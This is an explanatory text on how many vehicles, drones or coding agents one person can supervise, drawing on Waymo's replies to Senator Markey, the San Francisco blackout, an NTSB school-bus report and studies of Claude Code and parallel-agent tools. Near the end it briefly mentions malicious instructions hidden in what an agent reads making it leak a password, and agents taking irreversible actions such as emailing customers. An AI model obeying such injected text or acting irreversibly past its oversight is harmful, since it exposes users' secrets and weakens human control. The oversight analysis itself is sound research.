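In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Waymo's reply describes the process. When a vehicle meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a specific question, which software passes to an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path, such as one around an obstacle. The vehicle's software checks the advice against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In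 one case, a vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Meanwhile, the assistant returns to a general pool and may next receive a question from any other vehicle.

The vehicle keeps control of the driving throughout. Waymo states that vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies, and that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That average includes the time the assistant spends looking. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way signal delay alone as 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

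Remote assistance differs from two other arrangements that people often confuse with it.

| | Who steers and brakes | When the person looks | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor in the car | The software, unless the person takes over | All the time | One |
| Remote driver | The person, over a data link | All the time while driving | One at a time |
| Remote assistant | The software | When a vehicle asks | Many |

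A safety monitor has to notice trouble without being called, so the research on complacency applies directly to that job. A remotely driven car has no neglect time, so its driver can't handle a second car. Remote driving also depends on a fast connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

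Some companies combine these arrangements. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, according to the company's letter to Markey. They can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less and then drive at up to 10. Specially trained Waymo assistants can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, allows no remote control. If nobody answers a truck, it is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the vehicles.

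### Seventy assistants for three thousand vehicles

In its February post, Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles and the number of assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 at any given time. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, which allows an average of at most 1.4 minutes of attention per vehicle each hour. Human Progress takes the figures as proof that the cars are not remote-controlled, and on that point the arithmetic is convincing, because 70 people could not drive 3,000 taxis.

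The figures are much less informative about how busy the assistants are, because Waymo did not say how many of the vehicles were driving, how often they requested help or how long they waited for it.

The weekly mileage gives a rough estimate of how many vehicles were driving at once. Four million miles a week is about 8 miles an hour for each vehicle, day and night. If a taxi in service averages 15 miles an hour, only about half of the fleet is on the road on average. Each assistant then covers about 23 moving vehicles, and each vehicle can get up to 2.6 minutes of an assistant's time per hour. On a busy evening, the ratio would be closer to one assistant for every 43 moving vehicles.

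How often vehicles ask makes an even larger difference. If each request takes an assistant 20 seconds, 70 assistants can answer at most 12,600 requests an hour, or about four per vehicle. The published ratio would be the same whether each vehicle asked four times an hour, which would leave the assistants no spare time, or once a day, which would leave them idle for most of their shift. So one to 43 describes how Waymo staffs its fleet and doesn't measure fan-out.

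All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the number a trade secret. It also argued that the raw count of requests is of little use for judging its software, because vehicles resolve most requests on their own. That may be fair, but the effect on the assistants' workload depends on whether the vehicles resolve those requests before anyone opens them. Waymo added that requests per mile had fallen over time, but gave no figures.

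The ratio also counts different jobs together. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, while other assistants may only check whether a car is clean. The number leaves out other people who keep the fleet moving, such as the roadside crews who fetch stranded cars.

Waymo's fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At one assistant per 43 vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 assistants on duty. If Waymo kept 70, they could give each vehicle an average of less than 13 seconds of attention an hour, so requests would have to become much rarer or much shorter. Passenger numbers are a poor guide to this workload because empty taxis can get stuck too. Hubbard (2026),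 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026 but finds that the taxis drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Comparable ratios from other operators are scarce. Human Progress states that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. The rule reflects what regulators would accept, but doesn't show how many vehicles one person could have handled.

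### The evening the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others halted in the middle of intersections while drivers swerved around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day during a large power outage. The vehicles sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant that it was safe to go. These requests spiked during the outage, creating a backlog that delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution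 early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

According to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing in March, the cars had few problems early in the blackout, and requests overloaded the system only as the outage continued into the evening. Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each lasting two minutes or more according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area, so they stopped about twice each on average. Some reports of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis confuse stops with vehicles. Waymo knew of 62 cases in which its roadside staff or tow trucks had to fetch a vehicle, about one stop in 26.

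These cars' requests for help were correlated, unlike those of the machines in the earlier queueing example. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need the same help at once, and a car that gets it soon reaches another dark traffic light and needs help again.

A made-up case shows how sharply the waits can change. Suppose 500 vehicles are in the dark area, each reaches a dark traffic light after 2 minutes of driving, and 40 assistants are free to help. Each answer takes 30 seconds.

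| Arrangement | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| Vehicles ask at every light, 40 assistants | About 3.8 minutes |
| Vehicles ask at every light, 80 assistants | About 40 seconds |
| Vehicles ask at one light in four, 40 assistants | Almost none |

In the first row, the assistants can answer 80 questions a minute, but the vehicles would send 200 a minute if they never had to wait. Doubling the staff makes the wait much shorter but does not eliminate it, whereas having the vehicles ask less often does so with no extra staff.

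Most of Waymo's changes match the third row of the table. It gave the vehicles information about regional outages so that they would cross dark traffic lights "more decisively". The company also told the hearing that it had revised its emergency procedures and improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists a triage system for urgent problems among the changes, and notes that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation.

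Fewer requests also mean fewer chances for a person to correct the vehicle. This matters little if the software judges dark intersections well, but if it sometimes misjudges them, some vehicles that would have waited for an answer will instead cross at the wrong time, which can do more harm than a delay. Waymo's count of 7,000 successful crossings is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how well the software judges on its own, because it includes crossings that an assistant had confirmed.

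Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, adds staff or transfers work to another centre. Waymo also took cars off the road in December, but only after the backlog had formed.

A city emergency dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. A stopped taxi is often safe for the people inside it, but how much it harms everyone else depends on where it stops. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, whose experiments on supervising aircraft and robots appear in earlier sections, sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies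 use remote assistance. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies, starting in July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, but leaves companies to work out how many people that takes.

More assistants would not have solved every problem, either. Stanford CIS points out in a commentary on the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, someone has to move particular cars first. An assistant who answers one car's question and then goes on to a car elsewhere may never see that the two cars' problems are connected.

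### How many drones one pilot may oversee

A delivery drone can't simply stop and wait for help as a driverless taxi can, so the number of aircraft per person matters even more. Part 107, the US rule for small drones, forbids one person to pilot more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which the applicant gets only by satisfying the FAA that the operation can be safe under the waiver's terms. Large delivery companies generally fly as air carriers under a different rule, Part 135. The FAA sets their limits operator by operator, so the United States has had no single limit on the number of delivery drones per pilot.

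Case-by-case approval fits the evidence that fan-out varies with the aircraft and the task. The laboratory evidence doesn't establish a general number, and Cummings and Mitchell's participants each supervised only four simulated aircraft.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would move much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the company, and a flight coordinator would oversee flights and step in when necessary. A company making deliveries under the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 active drones. That limit applies to the company's whole fleet, not to the number of drones one person could supervise.

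Bad weather could make many drones call for help at once, as the power cut did with taxis. Suppose a storm makes 20 drones call one pilot at the same moment, each call takes a minute, and each drone has 10 minutes of battery left. The pilot can get to only 10 of them before the batteries run out. A single command that sends all 20 to a landing site would avoid the queue, as would drones that can land safely without asking. A regulator deciding how many drones one pilot can manage should therefore ask for evidence from emergencies that affect many drones at once, since months of calm flying would show only that one pilot can handle occasional, unrelated calls.

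### A wrong answer about a school bus

An assistant's prompt reply may still be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

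All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard can work when the sensors detect the danger, as with the cyclist. It is much weaker when the vehicle requests help with something its software can't determine, because the software then has little basis for rejecting the answer. In this case the vehicle relied on an unreliable assistant, whereas most research on calibrated trust studies how people rely on automated systems.

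The NTSB has yet to establish the cause. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but neither seems likely. Waymo requires US-based assistants to hold a licence, and the stop arms stayed out for the whole exchange, so a fraction of a second's delay could hardly have hidden them. Four other cars had driven past the bus by the time the assistant answered, which may have made the scene look normal, but this is only a guess.

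The laboratory studies of people judging single items are directly relevant to such mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people often miss a defect even when they look for it. An extra reminder to look would not have helped here either. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so they have a reason to be quick as well as careful. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certificate until they have retrained.

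Other findings apply less well here. An assistant who waits for calls can't be complacent about checking vehicles, because checking them isn't the job. It also doesn't matter much whether assistants can keep their trust in each vehicle separate, because they deal with each car for a few seconds, and cars with the same software probably share the same faults.

Assistants can still get tired, and the companies manage this quite differently. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, limits shifts to 7 hours and 45 minutes and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

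### Errors that nobody asks about

A remote assistant sees only the situations that a vehicle's software flags as uncertain. If a fleet meets 100,000 awkward situations and requests help with 1,000 of them, its assistants don't see the other 99,000.

| | Vehicle asks | Vehicle does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Vehicle's own plan is wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Share of plans that are wrong | 10% | 0.02% |
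| Errors left if assistants correct 95 of the 100 | 5 | 20 |

An assistant who sees only the requests would think the vehicles plan badly one time in ten, although the true figure for all situations is about one in 800. The company might overestimate its control over errors if it looks only at its assistants' 95% success rate, because four-fifths of the remaining errors never reached an assistant. Training the assistants to make no mistakes would reduce the remaining errors from 25 to 20.

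By December 2025, Texas officials had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue. The car in the January case first sent a question to an assistant. Assistants had no chance to stop any car that drove on without sending one, and its illegal pass would not appear in a record of requests.

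People outside the company found these failures. The bus in the January case, for example, had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. Without such cameras, a company could review a random sample of the situations in which its cars didn't request help. Given the numbers in the table, it would need to review about 15,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. It could learn more from fewer cases by reviewing the situations where a mistake would do the most harm, such as every encounter with a stopped school bus.

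Crash statistics reveal some of the errors that the cars didn't ask an assistant about. In its letter, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. This is the company's own analysis. It covers the cars and the assistants together, so it can't show what the assistants contribute, and it leaves out errors such as illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone. Assistants have little influence on crashes that happen within seconds. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

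The cases that reach assistants also change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that getting around unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. An assistant who was accurate on the old mix of cases may do better or worse on the new one, so a company has to measure accuracy again whenever an update changes the mix.

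## Coding agents: from approving each step to running several at once

Unlike Waymo's assistants, who see a car only when it sends a help request, developers can choose how closely to follow a coding agent. Claude Code usage records show how this choice differs between new and experienced users.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, in which the agent never asks for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had completed about 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

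Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise the agent. It suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures are also consistent with other explanations.

One possible explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that the users who stay differ from those who leave. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. If 30% of new users were enthusiasts who used automatic approval in 45% of their sessions, and the other 70% used it in 10%, the average would be about 20%. If enthusiasts then made up 90% of the people who reached 750 sessions, the average at that point would be about 41%, even though nobody had changed their habits. To rule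 this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

Default settings may also explain part of the rise. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user could not start a large task and walk away. Some people may have disliked this setting from the start but taken a while to change it. The automated check is now replacing approval prompts as the default, so the same curve would start at a different level.

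More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Suppose a new user corrects the agent in 12 of every 100 turns, refusing a command in 7 and interrupting in 5. Later she approves more commands automatically, so she refuses in 3 turns and interrupts in 9. Her interruption rate has almost doubled, but she still makes 12 corrections per 100 turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

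Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their mind about what they wanted (5%). If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Nobody can tell how well the monitoring works without a count of the turns that went wrong but were not interrupted.

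### When the agent stops itself

Agents start many of the interventions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to have the user choose between several approaches. A supervisor with several agents can use these questions to see where to look without checking each one. But more frequent questions on complex tasks don't show that the agent asks at the right moments, and as with the taxis, the count leaves out the errors it makes without asking.

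Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. People may still give complex tasks at least as much attention overall, because these tasks take more actions. If a simple task takes 10 actions and a complex one takes 100, a human is involved in about 9 actions on the simple task and 67 on the complex one. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

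Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it measures who makes the decisions rather than how people approve them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn.

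Those 2,400 words take about ten minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average adult reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. A developer who wanted to read everything from three agents would spend half an hour reading for each round of instructions. So once several agents are running, she has to decide what to leave unread.

### More tickets finished, but no more control

The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed started running agents in parallel mainly because they were tired of waiting for a single agent. They estimated that parallel work took up 45% of their coding time, almost as much as work with one agent. They had trouble noticing when an agent needed their input. They missed questions and errors most often, even though these required an immediate response, and would return to find a session stuck. One developer had let agents do overlapping work on the same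 project and then spent longer reconciling the differences than the tasks would have taken one after another.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help with these problems. Its planning screen finds tasks that depend on one another or would change the same file, and proposes an order for them. A logger saves and summarises each session. A dashboard shows what every agent is doing and blinks when one needs an answer.

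They tested it with 16 developers, nearly all of whom considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running parallel sessions. Each spent up to 20 minutes on one small app with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on another with only the usual coding assistant. The order varied between participants. Each app came with six tickets, or short descriptions of a change to make. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

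| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

Participants finished tickets 63% faster with the tool and ran about one more agent at their peak. The last three rows show no significant change. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in control, but they reported a far larger improvement in noticing when an agent needed them.

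The 63% could be too low or too high for real work. Fourteen of the 16 completed all six tickets with the tool, so some might have done more if there had been more to do. But nobody had to review the code or merge it into a larger project. At the measured rates, a ticket took about 2.2 minutes with the tool and 3.7 without. Adding five minutes of review per ticket after the agents had finished would raise the totals to 7.2 and 8.7 minutes and shrink the gain to about 20%. Twenty minutes is also too short for people to forget much about what each agent is doing, and that forgetting is a large part of the difficulty in a working day.

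### Knowing where to look and knowing what to change

Long and colleagues explain the dashboard with an example in which an agent is working on a program that imports data. The agent's card blinks because it needs a decision on whether the program should report an error after skipping a record. The developer can make that decision from her knowledge of the product. If the agent were rewriting the wrong part of the program, she would need to know how the code works, what the agent has changed and what it should do instead.

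A dashboard mostly speeds up the first two of Olsen and Wood's four parts of an interaction, choosing a system and recalling what it was doing. It helps much less with working out what the system should do. Suppose a correction takes 1 minute to notice the problem, 2 to recall the task, 5 to find the right solution and 1 to write the instruction. A tool that removes the first minute and halves the second step would cut the total only from 9 minutes to 7.

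The tool may even make it harder to work out what an agent should do. Two participants said that checking each session by hand refreshed their memory of what every agent was doing. Some people did this less when they had an overview that updated itself. One compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who focuses more on goals but has less detailed knowledge to draw on when an agent gets into trouble. These comments come from interviews, and the experiment didn't test how well anyone understood the code.

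ParallelPilot also detects only the signals that developers already relied on, such as a question or an error. An agent that works steadily on the wrong solution triggers none of them, so its status card looks the same as a successful agent's until it reports that it is done. Long and colleagues therefore want future tools to let developers move quickly from each status card to the code and the decisions behind it.

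That path is only useful to someone who understands what is at the end of it. Anthropic found that, in sessions up to April that ran into trouble, people rated as experts in the task still reached a confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices, who also gave up far more often. This fits the idea that correcting an agent takes knowledge of the problem, but it is not independent proof, because Claude rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the reverse.

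### Waits too short to use

A developer waiting for one agent could spend the time on another, if the wait is long enough. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. The participants could not predict how long a run would take. One said it might be over "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended. Even then, they had to keep the agent in mind, because it might finish, stall or ask something at any moment.

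In the experiment that followed, the median wait was about 75 seconds. If a developer needs 60 seconds to catch up on another agent's work, the original fan-out formula gives (75 + 60) / 60, or just over two agents. If agents run for 20 minutes and need 5 minutes of the developer's attention after each run, it gives five. So a developer may gain more from giving agents tasks that keep them busy longer than from filling short waits better.

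Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own, to make the short wait useful for the task already in progress. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, suggests directions to explore, and answers questions about the run. It can't change the work, so people can try out half-formed ideas without triggering an unwanted edit.

Sixteen people built small web apps or made short videos, once with Sidecar and once without. With Sidecar, they left the agent's tab in 7 of 63 waits, compared with 26 of 56 without it, and spent 13% of the waiting time in other tabs rather than 35%. They also felt their attention was less scattered. While the agent was still working, six people found decisions they didn't want, early enough to stop it or prepare a correction. One participant saw what kind of game the agent was building and intervened when using Sidecar,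 but without it understood the agent's work only once a finished screen appeared.

But the median rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of the effort went into the task, and some into interpreting suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing. That effort may be worthwhile for someone supervising one agent, but for someone supervising three, Sidecar takes up attention that the other two could have used. Pu and colleagues gave each person only one agent. They measured how people spent their waits and how they felt about them, not whether the finished apps and videos were better.

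*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite situation, in which the user is busy with other work and gives the agent only a few seconds at a time. It aims to keep tasks going while the user is away and make them easy to understand on return. The design stores each task's goal, limits, current state, available actions and history together, so the user doesn't have to piece them together from an old conversation. The user can *delegate* a new or changed goal in words, *adjust* something with a button or slider, or *check* the current state at a glance.

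Jin and colleagues' prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades when nothing needs attention. The examples include background music, a countdown and a comparison of two share prices, each of which has a state that fits on a label. A label could also show that a coding agent is waiting for an answer, but not whether the agent has chosen a good design. The researchers support their argument with a prototype and scenarios, so they have yet to establish how much attention the design saves.

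They also leave open what to do when several agents need attention at about the same time. Grouping their requests would interrupt the user less often but delay urgent ones. Suppose nine questions reach a developer in an hour, and she needs 3 minutes after each interruption to get back into her own work. She loses 27 minutes. If the software collects the questions and shows them every 15 minutes, she loses at most 12. But each question then waits an extra 7.5 minutes on average, or about 68 minutes for all nine. Grouping is worthwhile if saving a minute of an agent's waiting is worth less than about a fifth of a minute of her time, which is plausible for a routine coding task but not for one that is holding up a colleague.

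### Did review become the limit?

Faster agents also produce more code for someone to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally review before it joins the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. They nearly did so in the tenth month.

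To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using the tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when someone started, then kept growing with use. Under the strictest comparison, it reached 1.5 times the earlier level at the observed amount of use, and twice the earlier level only after about nine months of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools.

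Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The usage logs record each developer's monthly use of the tools but not how many agents ran at once, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from parallel work.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still leave no comment, but the pull requests were also larger, so it is less likely that reviewers had less to say.

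Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on each of ten pull requests a week, or five hours in total. If the number of pull requests doubles, the reviewer has to spend ten hours a week, spend only fifteen minutes on each, or leave some to software. If the company had insisted on half an hour of human review for each, output could have doubled only if reviewers gave up other work. Human review was therefore becoming the limit on output, and the company got past it by relying less on people.

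The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it did not decline at all. Developers reverse only the changes whose defects they notice, and the study ended in the month when output came close to the target, so defects in the newest code had little time to surface. Even at a flat rate, a company that merges twice as many changes has twice as many reversals.

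### Undoing a mistake after accepting it

Stepping in only when needed suits software better than it suits much physical work. An agent can work on a separate copy of a project, which the developer can discard if the result is bad, and automatic tests can check every change in minutes. A coding agent waiting for an answer wastes time, but a stopped driverless taxi can block an intersection, so a developer can accept longer queues than a taxi company can. Anthropic cautions that people may be slower to move from approving each step to monitoring where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Success with coding agents is therefore weak evidence that one pilot could supervise many drones.

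Developers also can't undo everything an agent does. Anthropic sampled nearly one million agent actions across all kinds of work, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so the same rate would mean about one irreversible action for every three sessions. The rate in coding may well be lower, but a developer with several agents runs many sessions a week. Willison worries more about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads than about accidental damage. If such instructions make an agent send out a password, restoring the project's files won't undo the leak.

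An undo function also helps only once someone notices the mistake. A stuck robot stands still, but faulty code can look exactly like finished work, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects. Once the developer accepts such code, it no longer appears among the tasks that need her attention.

Suppose an agent writes code that rounds some prices incorrectly. If the developer notices before accepting the code, she can fix it in ten minutes. If she notices three months later, the fix still takes ten minutes, but the company has sent out wrong invoices, and agents may have written other code that relies on the faulty prices. The rule for how often to check assumes that a failure does damage until someone finds it. A defect like this starts doing damage when she accepts the code, so she has to keep checking after that, for instance by recalculating a few of each month's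 invoices by hand.
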